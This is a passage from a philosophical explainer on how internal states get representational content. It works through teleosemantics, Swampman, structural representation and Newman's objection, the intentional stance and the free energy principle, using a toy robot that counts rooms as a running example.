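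Fodor's test correctly rules out room 4 as the content of "3". If nobody ever carried the robot, the counter would never read "3" in room 4, but it would still read "3" in room 3. But the test also favours moves over rooms. If builders added a white room between rooms 1 and 2, the counter would read "3" in a different place, but still after two moves. The link between "3" and room 3 therefore depends on the link between "3" and two moves, not the other way round. So by this test, the counter's content is proximal and the carried robot has made no mistake.

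Fodor argued that no single proximal signal plays this role for human thoughts. We can recognise a cat by its shape, its miaow or somebody's report, and we can always learn new ways. The robot has only one way to tell that it is in room 3.

Dretske faced the same problem with certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads down to the oxygen-free mud they need. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could equally say that the magnets misrepresent where the mud is or that they correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field, which in this case doesn't lead to the mud.

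Dretske's 1986 solution was to require that the agent be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. A second sensor isn't enough, because if room 3 were colder than the others and the robot had a thermometer, "3" could still mean "two moves since red, or cold". Only an open-ended ability to learn new cues rules out every such fixed list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the problem. The requirement also seems to exclude innate perception, although an animal born able to see presumably sees objects rather than patterns of light from the start.

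### What a brain in a vat can think about

If content depends on causes outside the agent, two agents with identical internal states can be thinking about different things. Hilary Putnam used this idea in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to argue that we can't be brains in vats, at least of one kind.

Putnam's argument starts from the claim that a word can refer to a kind of thing only if its users have some causal connection with things of that kind. An ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand has not depicted Churchill, because it has never had any contact with him, even indirectly. If a brain has always been in a vat, computer signals cause it to use the word "tree", and no tree has ever played a part. The same is true of the word "vat". When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" refers at most to whatever in the computer produces its experiences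 of vats. The brain is not inside any such thing, so its thought is false. The thought is also false for somebody with an ordinary body, so nobody in either situation can think it truly.

The argument doesn't apply to a brain that surgeons removed last night, because its word "vat" would still refer to vats. If people who knew about vats had written the program, the brain might be connected to vats through them, so Putnam supposed that the machinery had come about by chance. Anybody who rejects the causal requirement can also reject the conclusion. Even those who accept the requirement may find the result less reassuring than it sounds, because they can know that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false in their own language without knowing what "vat" refers to in that language. To know that, they would need to know which situation they were in.

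The argument is about what the brain's thoughts refer to, so it gives the brain no new way to find out where it is. Similarly, a robot in a ring of alternating colours and a robot in an endless corridor may have identical memories, but only the first robot's memories have ever been connected to a ring.

### What a state is for

A state can misrepresent only if there is a standard it can fail to meet, and biological functions provide such standards. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. A damaged gland that secretes none still has that function, so we can say it is malfunctioning. On the usual account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. Many philosophers accept that learning can create functions in a similar way.

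Teleosemantics bases content on functions like these. In Dretske's version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The state can fail to perform this function, so it can be wrong.

Functions don't immediately settle which content a state has, because selection usually favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose haemoglobin changed shape. The new shape let them take up more oxygen, so they could live on higher ground, where they found better pasture, grew healthier and had more young. All these effects helped preserve the trait, so it is hard to say which is its function.

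Philosophers' favourite example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet. Its visual system responds to specks, and this leads it to catch flies, which feed it. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea disagree about whether the signal in the frog's brain means that there is a speck, a fly or some food.

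### Three accounts of the frog and the counter

Millikan divides every system of representation into a producer, which makes the signals, and a consumer, which acts on them. A signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that led selection to preserve that consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, for example, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means "danger here, now".

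In the frog, the consumer of the signal is the mechanism that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. It succeeds when there is food where the tongue lands. The signal therefore means "frog food there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. This also explains why the content is distal, about the food rather than the light on the retina, since only the food can feed the frog.

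The counter's consumer is the mechanism that stops the robot. Stopping at "3" has helped the robot only when the charger was there, so on a simple application of Millikan's theory, "3" means "charger here", which is false in room 4.

Critics object that the frog needs more than food. A diseased fly or a nearby crow would spoil its meal, so they argue that the signal would have to mean "healthy food there, and no crow". Millikan replies that what reaches the frog's eyes carries no information about whether the food is healthy or a crow is nearby, so its visual system can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to such a specific condition.

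On **Neander**'s producer-based account, a perceptual state represents whatever selection favoured its producer for responding to. A frog's visual system can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. The frog would misrepresent if brain damage led it to produce the signal for something large, such as an experimenter's hand.

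The visual system responds both to the speck and to the light that reaches the retina from it, so Neander needs an extra rule to conclude that the signal represents the speck. Under this rule, the signal represents the speck because responding to the light was a means of responding to the speck, and not the reverse.

Neander's theory covers only perception, but we can try extending it to the counter. The robot's earlier visit to the red room and its two moves since then cause both the counter to read "3" and the robot to be in room 3. Being in room 3 doesn't itself cause the reading. If a state can represent only its causes, the reading's content would have to be something like "the red room was two moves ago", which is still true after the accident. Ganson raises a similar problem about vision. Some cues to an object's distance are only statistically connected with it, yet we seem to be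 able to use them to see how far away the object is.

For Shea, internal states often get their content from the correlations that most directly explain how the whole system performs its task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, from varied starting points and despite disturbances, and that a designer intended or a past process stabilised. This process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival.

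The frog's signal correlates with both specks and flies. The correlation with flies directly explains how frogs get fed, while the correlation with specks explains it only if we add that specks are usually flies. Shea concludes that the signal means roughly "fly there", and that there is no fact about whether "fly" or "flying food" is the better translation, since a system this simple does not use the distinction.

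One of Shea's examples is a toy robot that moves along a line until it reaches a charger. One component tracks the robot's position, another tracks the charger's position, and a third tracks the distance between them. Our robot's counter resembles the first component, and the number at which the robot has learned to stop resembles the second. On this account, "3" on the counter means "I am in room 3", which is false after the accident.

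Shea also suggests a test, which is to ask which correlation, if strengthened, would most improve the system's performance. The counter already correlates perfectly with moves since red, so that correlation can't be strengthened. But a device that detected when somebody picked the robot up and corrected the counter would make "3" a better guide to room 3, and the robot would reach its charger more often. The test is only evidence and can mislead, but here it supports the distal content.

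| Account | Content of the frog's signal | Wrong about a pellet? | Content of "3" | Wrong in room 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food there | yes | charger here | yes |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving there | no | the red room was two moves ago | no |
| Shea | fly there | yes | I am in room 3 | yes |

Millikan's and Shea's accounts would give different results if somebody had carried the charger to room 4 along with the robot. The robot would recharge as usual. The counter would be right if "3" means "charger here" but wrong if it means "I am in room 3". On the second reading, the stored number for the charger's position would also be wrong, and the robot would succeed by luck because the two errors would cancel out.

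These disagreements are partly about what content is supposed to explain. Neander wants contents that fit the science of how a frog's visual system picks out prey, which describes the system's sensitivity to shape and motion. Shea wants contents that explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. A toad that moves to a place full of dark specks that aren't flies will go hungry, and we can't explain why by saying that its signal correctly represents dark specks. Similarly, someone repairing our robot's counter needs to know that it counts moves since red, but someone who asks why the robot is waiting in room 4 will get a better answer from "it has its location wrong".

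### Optimised to reflect the world

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski puts less emphasis on biology. He holds that something means what it has been optimised to reflect. The optimisation could be evolution, learning in a brain, a person choosing words or the training of a neural network.

This definition explains why we say that the counter is about the room and not the reverse. Mutual information can't explain this because it is symmetric, meaning that the room carries exactly as much information about the counter as the counter does about the room. Learning adjusted the robot's use of its counter to fit the rooms, but nothing adjusted the rooms to fit the counter. If a decorator had numbered the doors by copying the counter's readings, the numbers on the doors would have been about the counter.

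It also avoids a regress, because optimisation can fit a state to the world without anybody reading that state. People often compare beliefs to maps. A map has meaning because people draw and read it, which they can do only because their own thoughts already have meaning. If those thoughts are maps too, they seem to need a reader inside the head, or homunculus, whose thoughts would need another reader, and so on.

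The regress can end at an optimiser that has no mind, such as natural selection. It may continue when the optimiser has a mind. To know what a word reflects, for example, we may have to know what its speaker was trying to do, and the speaker's goals have content that also needs explaining.

Lies are a harder case because someone who says "the sun is green today" has not chosen the words to fit the facts, but the sentence still means that the sun is green. Demski suggests looking at the wider community, which keeps words meaningful by discouraging lies and correcting misuse. If Demski called a hose a "wire", we could say that Demski meant a hose, but the word "wire" would still not mean a hose. An alternative is to define a statement's meaning by the thought it is meant to produce in the listener. But then we need to explain the content of that thought, which might in turn depend on what the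 thought is meant to communicate.

Demski's definition doesn't determine what our counter means. The robot learned by being rewarded for reaching the charger, and the counter helped by reflecting the robot's moves, its location and the presence of the charger at the same time. To choose between these, we would need to say which kind of accuracy the learning process was optimising, and Millikan, Neander and Shea disagree on that question.

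### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of a living person. Even close friends can't tell this copy, called Swampman, from the original. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions depend on history, his brain states have no functions. Most versions of teleosemantics then imply that those states have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

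Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could imagine water made of something else, but this didn't make it possible. David Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Other philosophers have tried to define functions without history, for example by what would contribute to an organism's survival. Shea objects that almost any behaviour would contribute to survival in some circumstances.

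Shea accepts the conclusion for simple systems and argues that it is less strange than it seems. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop happens to assemble two copies of our robot, one that stops at "3" and one that stops at "4". At that moment nothing makes one robot's stopping place a success and the other's a failure, so neither robot has made a mistake that false content could explain. Once the first robot has recharged a few times, stopping in room 3 has helped it keep going, so if somebody then carries it to room 4, it has gone wrong. On this view, a robot assembled by chance acquires content soon after it starts interacting with the world. Shea leaves open whether a swamp human's conscious thoughts would have content from the start.

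Demski calls a thing historically optimised if some process actually shaped it, and structurally optimised if supposing that it serves a purpose helps us predict it. Swampman is structurally but not historically optimised. So is a cloud of gas whose atoms spell out "1+1=2" for an instant by chance, as must happen somewhere in a large enough universe. Swampman's thoughts and the gas both have meaning if structure is enough for meaning, but neither does if history is necessary.

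Demski treats this as a choice between definitions and finds either acceptable. Even under the historical definition, Swampman's brain would soon start adjusting its thoughts to fit the swamp, but the pattern in the gas would vanish at once.

James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted the discussion, wants to attribute content to Swampman but not to the gas. Diacoumis proposes that content requires a producer and a consumer that play the right roles, whether or not selection shaped them. The gas lacks both, while Swampman has them. But Diacoumis concedes that without a history of selection, it may be unclear which consumer a state is for. In the frog's case, that history gave the consumer its function.

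### States that are always wrong

Theories of this kind allow occasional errors, but have trouble with errors that occur every time. Suppose a fault makes the counter go to 2 instead of 1 in the red room. It now reads "4" in room 3, and a robot that learns with this fault will learn to stop at "4". As a room number, the counter is one too high every time. But according to both Millikan and Shea, it is always right, because "4" has come to mean "charger here" or "I am in room 3".

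That seems reasonable for the robot, but Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, argues that some mental states could be wrong every time. Perhaps nothing in the world has colour in the way our experience suggests. Seeing tomatoes as red would then always be a mistake, although a reliable one that helps us find ripe tomatoes. Our sense of heaviness might be another example, since we may experience weight as belonging to the object itself when it depends on the object's relation to the Earth. This would explain why people are tempted to think that something hard to lift here would be just as hard to lift on the moon.

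Teleosemantics allows this kind of error only temporarily, for example after the environment changes. If the new situation lasts and the state is still useful, selection starts to preserve it for what it does now, and its content changes to match. Mendelovici objects that we could then prove that colours exist just by showing that colour experiences represent them and are useful in the right way, without examining what colours are or whether anything has them.

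The philosopher Marc Artiga replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2013. He argued that if a state represents the property that explains why selection preserved it, that property must have existed, because something that never existed can't explain anything. For Artiga, this is just what the theory claims. Mendelovici answers by comparing it to a theory on which people imagine something if and only if it is true. That theory implies that whatever people imagine is true. Its defender could say that, on the theory, this only means that whatever is true is true, but that would not make imagination a good guide to the future.

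The comparison shows that Artiga can't defend teleosemantics just by restating it, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Its supporters can say that colour experiences represent ways in which surfaces reflect light, which do exist. They can also allow for some reliable errors if a state has more than one use. Shea discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a creature always represents predators 30 feet away as being 20 feet away, and benefits because it runs faster. If the state's only function is to guide running, nothing makes its content 20 feet. But if it also guides another action that works only at 20 feet, that use could make its content 20 feet, and the state would then be wrong when the creature runs from a predator 30 feet away. Heaviness could be a similar case, since we use our sense of it both to lift things and to reason about them.

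### Content from the correction of errors

The accounts so far explain a state's content mostly by its past. Buckner instead explains it by how the agent would correct its representations. On his account, a state represents the property that it would probably come to indicate better if the agent's learning from errors changed it.

Buckner discusses systems that learn by predicting their own sensory input. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, and when they don't appear, it gives more weight to quacking the next time it has to recognise a duck. Over many such corrections, the state that controls its behaviour responds to ducks more reliably. This improvement is why the state was already about ducks when the decoy triggered it, and why the animal was wrong.

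The animal can detect that something is wrong without knowing the content, by comparing the input it expected with the input it received. So the account isn't circular, even though the content depends on errors and an error is a failure to match the content. The account also doesn't require the future to affect the present, because the content depends on where learning is likely to lead, given the animal and its environment as they are now.

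After the accident, our robot gets an error signal of this kind. It is in room 4 but its counter is at "3", so if it moves once more, it expects a white wall and sees a red one. The counter then goes to 1, which corrects the robot's record of its location but doesn't prevent the same mistake next time. A robot that learned from the error might discover that its wheels spin freely before such surprises, and treat this as a sign that it has lost its place. If such corrections would make "3" a better guide to room 3, then "3" already means "room 3", and the carried robot is wrong about where it is. If the robot can't learn this way, its counter has no content of this kind, though Buckner allows that it may have a simpler kind.

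The same goes for frogs, if they never learn to stop snapping at pellets. As Buckner puts it, "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". In a well-known experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant rival couldn't see. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether chimpanzees represent what the rival sees or only the direction of its gaze. On Buckner's theory, if they represent seeing, they should be able to learn new signs of it that have nothing to do with gaze, and an experiment could test this.

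A weakness of the theory is that its definition refers to "properly functioning" learning. Whether Swampman has contents of this kind therefore depends on what makes learning function properly. If learning functions properly because of its evolutionary history, the theory still has the old problem that Swampman lacks such a history and so has no such contents.

Forward-looking content is also limited to distinctions the agent could learn to make. Suppose the charger is in room 3 of colouring B, where rooms 1 and 3 are both red, and the robot can't sense whether it is charging. Robots that stop in red rooms last longer than robots that stop in white ones, so selection preserves the habit. Under Millikan's theory, the state that makes them stop means "charger here", and it is false half the time. Under Buckner's, it can mean at most "red room", because the robot can't detect any error that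 would help it make the state a better indicator of the charger.

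## Content from shared structure and from interpretation

On the accounts so far, each reading of the robot's counter gets its content separately, from what it correlates with, what it is for or how the robot would correct it. On a road map, by contrast, once we know what a few dots stand for, we can work out which towns the other dots represent, because the distances between dots match the distances between towns. Some philosophers think internal states can also represent parts of the world by being arranged in the same way as those parts.

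A robot described earlier has a memory of this kind. In colouring A, where only room 1 is red, a robot that may have to stop in room 1, 2 or 3 needs four memory states. Each move takes its memory from one state to the next, in the same order as the rooms.

### When a memory is arranged like the rooms

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations. In Shea's version, V is a relation between internal states and H is a relation between things in the world. A function f assigns a thing in the world to each internal state. The two structures correspond if, for every pair of internal states,

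V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

For the robot, V means "a move can change the first memory state into the second", and H means "a move can take the robot from the first room to the second". The function f assigns room 1 to state 1, room 2 to state 2 and so on. V holds between states 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. H holds between the corresponding rooms and no others, so the condition is met.

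Two internal states can correspond to the same thing. If the robot had two memory states for room 2 and chose between them at random, the match would still hold. The relations V and H don't have to resemble each other. V is a change in some circuit, and H is a trip through a doorway.

A memory like this can be wrong in two ways. If builders add a room between rooms 2 and 3, the memory will still go from state 2 to state 3 in one move, so it will be wrong about how the rooms connect. If somebody carries the robot to another room instead, the ring of memory states will still match the rooms, but the current state will correspond to the wrong room.

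### Why the agent has to use the likeness

Structural correspondence is very common. Shea points out that the pebbles on a London parade ground have always corresponded structurally to the towns and rivers of India under some mapping. The colonial Survey of India was still a huge achievement because it produced paper maps that people could use to measure distances.

For this reason, most structural accounts add that the agent must use the resemblance. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) quotes Lee and Calder's summary of this consensus, in which the system has a task, the result depends on a component that structurally resembles the relevant things, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) calls the resemblance a "fuel of success".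 The phrase is meant causally, in the interventionist sense that one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second.

We can apply this test to the robot. Suppose somebody rewires its memory to go through the states in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. If the robot starts in room 1 and has to stop in room 3, it will reach memory state 3 after three moves instead of two, and stop in room 4. Damaging the resemblance makes the robot fail, so the resemblance was helping it succeed.

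A well-known example from the philosopher Robert Cummins works in much the same way. A driverless car has to get through a maze without sensors for the walls. As it drives, its wheels pull a card with a long slot past a pin. When the slot bends to the right, the pin turns the front wheels to the right. If the slot has the same bends as the maze and the car starts in the right place, it gets through.

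For Cummins, a representation's structure determines its content, and the way the system uses it determines its target, the thing it is supposed to represent. An error is a mismatch between the two. If we put the car in the wrong maze, the card still represents a route whose bends match its own, but that is the wrong content for its new target. This makes error easy to explain, but it also means that the card represents every route with those bends, and that the robot's memory represents every ring of four.

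Shea instead holds that a structure's content depends partly on how the structure is used. The agent's processing must be sensitive to the relation V, the relation H must matter to the agent's tasks, and the correspondence between them must directly explain how the agent performs those tasks. The car meets these conditions if getting through the maze is its task, because it works out its position from how far it has driven and the shape of the card. If it constantly detected its position in some other way, it would not be using the spatial relations on the card to work out where it is. The same goes for the robot, whose ring of memory states lets it keep track of the rooms without reading the room number again after every move.

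Vervet monkeys' alarm calls are an example of an unused correspondence. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could rank the calls by how far off the ground each predator usually is, and this ranking would match a relation in the world. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never use the ranking, so the calls don't represent height.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that structural representations also differ from detectors, such as thermometers, though other philosophers deny this. The possible heights of the mercury in a thermometer are in the same order as the temperatures, so a detector has a structure too. Shea's discussion of honeybees suggests that the difference is in how the structure is used. Different dances stand for different directions in a systematic way, but a bee follows one dance at a time and doesn't compare it with others.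 A thermostat also uses one reading at a time, whereas someone planning a route on a map has to use the relations between several of its parts.

### The map in a rat's brain

The best-known evidence for structural representation in animals comes from place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. One cell might fire in the top right corner of a box, and another halfway along the left wall.

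Place cells would be useful even if they only detected locations. For example, a rat could learn to press a lever whenever a particular cell fired, which wouldn't require any relation between the cells. Place cells aren't laid out in the brain like the places they respond to, but cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. As Shea explains, this is the evidence that they form a map.

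Even while a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells can fire in sequences that match routes it has taken before or is about to take. Some of these sequences lead to places where the rat has found food, or where it has only seen somebody put food.

Shea's account of what the sequences are for depends on models of how rats plan. If a rat compares possible routes and chooses the one with the shortest sequence, it is using the links between cells to stand in for distances between places. This correspondence then helps explain how the rat can reach food efficiently from many starting points. On Shea's account, the consecutive firing of two linked cells therefore represents that two places are close together.

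Correlation still has a role here, because which place a cell represents depends mainly on where it fires as the rat moves about. But Shea thinks a new cell that had never responded to a location could still represent one if it had the right links to the other cells, like an unlabelled dot on a map. The links match both the absolute and the relative distances between places, and Shea accepts that nothing may settle which of these they represent.

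### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the qualities of our perceptions but only the structure of their causes. If we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that the stimuli form a series in some respect, but not in what respect.

The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. He describes a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but nobody knows the person opposite. The group has the structure of a ring. To describe this structure, we need to know only who is related to whom, not what the relation is.

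Any four objects, such as a teapot, a shoe, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower, also form a ring under some relation. We can define one that holds between the teapot and the shoe, the shoe and the Moon, the Moon and the tower, and the tower and the teapot, because Russell's logic counts any set of pairs as a relation. We can match the objects with the robot's four memory states in 24 ways, and for each one we can define a relation that makes the structures correspond.

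So if all we know about four objects is that some relation arranges them in a ring, we know only that there are four of them. Likewise, if all we know about the whole world is that *some* relation gives it a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains.

Russell wrote to Newman that his statements had been "either false or trivial", according to a letter that Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote at length. Russell added that he had always assumed that unperceived events were continuous in space and time with perceived ones. (In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter, so how much Russell conceded is open to dispute.)

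Newman considered the obvious reply that the relation between the teapot and the shoe isn't real, because its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. He answered it with an example. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and want a relation that holds between a and each of the others but not among the others. "Named by letters from different alphabets" is such a relation. It is more than a list of pairs, but it is still trivial.

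Russell could instead require that the relations be important. But we can't judge which relations among unperceived events are important if all we know about them is which events they connect. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world. In 1928, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed something close to this by making "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that we can experience, a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman, because pure logic doesn't include claims about which relations are natural.

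Philosophers have continued to look for a suitable restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Melia and Saatsi suggested in 2006 that claims about structure could include notions such as naturalness and causal significance. Demopoulos objected that a theory can also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. In *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, Yudell (2010) argues that their proposal to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" works only if we also restrict which properties count, so we may need natural properties after all.

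Newman concluded that we have to know at least one relation directly. The proposed relation was "causal proximity", which holds between events that are next to each other in space and time. We can then say something substantial about the world by describing its structure with respect to that relation. But this gives up Russell's claim that we know *only* structure.

### Which ring of four the memory represents

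Newman's objection applies to the robot too. The robot's ring of memory states matches the rooms, but it also matches the four seasons, the beats in a bar of 4/4 time, and any other cycle of four, so structure alone can't make the memory about rooms.

Requiring the relations to be causal helps somewhat. A move causes the memory to change state and the robot to change rooms, while no such causal relation connects a teapot to a shoe. But physical causes also lead from one season to the next, so the seasons meet this requirement too.

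The requirement of use excludes the seasons. The robot reaches its charger because its memory matches the rooms, and it would do so just as reliably on a planet without seasons. It doesn't have to describe the relation between rooms or know that the relation is important, because it encounters that relation through its wheels whenever it moves. In this respect, its situation differs from the one Newman discussed, in which somebody has to say what they know about the world without already being able to refer to any relation in it.

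How the robot uses its memory doesn't always settle what the memory represents. Suppose the robot moves exactly once per season. It stops to charge in memory state 3 because of where the charger is, and closes a window in memory state 4 because of the winter cold. The memory then helps the robot partly by matching the rooms and partly by matching the seasons, so Shea's account would have to say that it represents both. As with the counter, the memory also matches the number of moves since the robot last saw red, and Shea again prefers the rooms to that count.

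We also have to determine which memory state represents which room. The ring of four states can match the ring of four rooms in four ways, because we can pair state 1 with any room and continue from there. In colouring A, the red wall leaves only one match, since the robot always goes to state 1 when it sees red. In colouring B, where rooms 1 and 3 are both red, two matches remain. Only something the robot can't observe, such as where its designer put it at the start, could determine which is right.

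### The intentional stance

On structural accounts, content depends on the agent and its dealings with the world. Daniel Dennett instead starts with someone predicting what the agent will do. We could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move is much easier. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On this view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them.

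In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express part of this idea mathematically. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of sensor readings. The theorist makes up an environment, which doesn't have to be the one the system is really in, and defines success within it. If no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once there, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and trying to succeed.

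Usually, many such attributions fit the same behaviour. In an example based on one of theirs, there is a 90% chance that a robot has just succeeded and is now in room X, where only button A would bring a second success. Otherwise it failed and is in room Y, where only button B works. It can't tell the rooms apart. If it only needs to succeed once, it should press B, because it has nothing left to gain in room X. Pressing B fits a robot that thinks it is probably in X but only cares about what happens in Y, and it also fits a robot that is certain it is in Y.

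The same freedom means every system has at least one permissible attribution. If a system always responds in the same way to the same readings, we can say it believes that any other response would remove all chance of success. This attribution fits a stone as well as a chess computer. McGregor and colleagues doubt it would ever be useful, and they acknowledge their mathematics doesn't yet measure which attributions are better. They suspect the answer may involve the limits on an agent's memory and computing power.

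### Beliefs that change consistently

An observer can also attribute beliefs to a system's internal states, instead of only to its behaviour. In work that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor published in 2021, an interpretation map ψ assigns a probability distribution over some hidden variable to every internal state. The map is consistent if the attributed beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. When an observation o takes the system from state m to state m′,

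ψ(m′) = ψ(m) updated on o

This is a constraint, but it often leaves many interpretations open. Suppose a machine watches coin tosses and counts the heads and tails. We can interpret it as trying to learn how biased the coin is. If we say that it began by treating every bias as equally likely, then after three heads and one tail it gives the next toss a probability of 4/6, or 0.67, of landing heads. We can also say that it began fairly confident that the coin was fair, as if it had already seen nine heads and nine tails. The probability is then 13/24, or 0.54. Both interpretations follow Bayes' rule at every step. If the machine also made bets, they could rule out one of the interpretations.

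The observer also chooses the hidden variable. We can interpret the robot's four memory states as certainty about which room it is in. Or we can say that it believes each of its moves advances the year by one season, and that its sensor shows red only in autumn. State 1 then means autumn, state 2 winter, state 3 spring and state 4 summer. In colouring A, every reading the robot gets fits these beliefs. The regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues, which attributes sets of possible world states instead of probabilities, allows similar choices.

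### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, which is a stronger claim. It starts by dividing a physical system into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, the Markov blanket. The blanket includes the system's sensors and the parts through which it acts. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the external states from the internal ones, or about the internal states from the external ones.

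Internal and external states can still vary together, because both vary with the blanket. Suppose that when a sensor reads b, the external temperature averages 2b and some internal quantity averages b/2. The average external temperature is then always four times the average internal quantity. The principle's supporters interpret the internal state as encoding a belief about what is outside, and say the system behaves as if it were updating that belief.

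McGregor and colleagues contrast their approach with work on the free energy principle, which tends to look for a single privileged belief for each internal state, about the environment the system is actually in or typically encounters. That restriction would exclude the robot's supposed beliefs about the seasons. Friston and others have also applied the principle to physical systems that aren't alive, so it would attribute such beliefs to a great many things.

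In 2021, Martin Biehl and colleagues pointed out that different papers on the principle define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. They also gave counterexamples to a central result in the original version, and argued that the remaining mathematics did not justify describing the system as doing Bayesian inference. They left open whether the general idea was worth pursuing, and supporters have since revised the theory.

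In 2022, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested a later version of the argument on linear, noisy, weakly coupled systems, which are some of the simplest it should cover. The required conditions held for only a narrow range of these systems. The argument also equated the way average states change with the average of the changes, and the two are not equal in general when a system's state depends on its history.

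A slow thermometer's reading depends on the room's recent temperatures as well as its current one. If the room has just warmed up to 20 °C, the thermometer might read 17 °C. If the room has just cooled to 20 °C, it might read 23 °C. The average of these two readings is correct, but the thermometer doesn't show it in either case.

For agents with memory, the current sensor reading may not even form a Markov blanket. Suppose our robot is in colouring A, knows where it is and moves at every step. Its sensor reading carries 0.81 bits of information about the room, but its memory carries all 2 bits. When it sees white, its memory and its location still vary together perfectly, so the current reading doesn't separate them as a Markov blanket should. If it did, the memory could carry no more information about the room than the reading does.

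### Whether content is real if many interpretations fit

Suppose two interpretations of the robot are equally consistent, but the same memory state means "room 3" under one and "spring" under the other. We could conclude that the robot's memory has no real content. Talk of its beliefs would then be a convenient way to predict its behavior, and a claim that the carried robot was wrong about its location would partly reflect the speaker's choice of interpretation. This view also brings back the regress about map readers, because an interpreter's own thoughts need content too.

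Dennett resisted this conclusion in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. On his account, a pattern in some data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. The pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. Different observers may pick out different patterns in the same data, and each can be real. Virgo and colleagues likewise regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as a real property of the system. The stone's supposed belief that it must do exactly what it does doesn't let us describe the stone more briefly, so it would fail Dennett's test.

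In the robot's case, all the good interpretations share a cycle of four conditions, in which each move leads to the next condition and one of the four looks red. The conditions are rooms in some interpretations and seasons in others. Everything the interpretations share concerns the robot's own moves and readings, so if only this shared part is real, the robot has proximal content and no distal content.

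We can say that the robot's representations are about rooms only if we consider where the robot is and why its behaviour works there, as Shea and Millikan do. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave this out, because they want to know which attributions a system's behaviour allows. Their results show that behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's beliefs, but leave open whether behaviour, history and surroundings together do.

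### Agents without content

Some researchers think many agents need no content at all. Rodney Brooks, who argued that the world is its own best model, built robots out of simple layers that connected sensors to motors. One layer might avoid obstacles while another made the robot wander. No central part of the robot kept a description of its surroundings.

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that simple minds respond to particular things in the world, and that evolution has shaped their internal states to guide these responses. But they deny that such states have content that can be true or false. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) sets out Hutto and Myin's argument. A state that covaries with something, and has the function of guiding a response to it, doesn't yet have the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". Hutto and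 Myin call the difficulty of explaining how the first kind of function could lead to the second the Hard Problem of Content. They conclude that content arises only with social practices, so humans have it but simple minds do not.

Mann and Pain reply that teleosemantics can appeal to more than covariation. A correlation holds across many cases, but a function can also require a particular signal to match a particular state of affairs. A honeybee's dance, for example, is supposed to match the direction of food. If there is no food in the direction it indicates, Mann and Pain think that mismatch is enough to make the dance false.

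Hutto and Myin also require that a state represent its object in a particular way. Room 3 is also the room opposite the red one, and someone could believe that the charger is in room 3 without realising that it is in the room opposite the red one. Nothing in the robot's memory distinguishes these two ways of thinking about the room. McGregor and colleagues note a similar limit in their own formalism, which can't distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics doesn't have to meet this second requirement. They point out that Ruth Millikan explains how people can fail to realise that two names refer to the same thing without supposing that the names present it in different ways.

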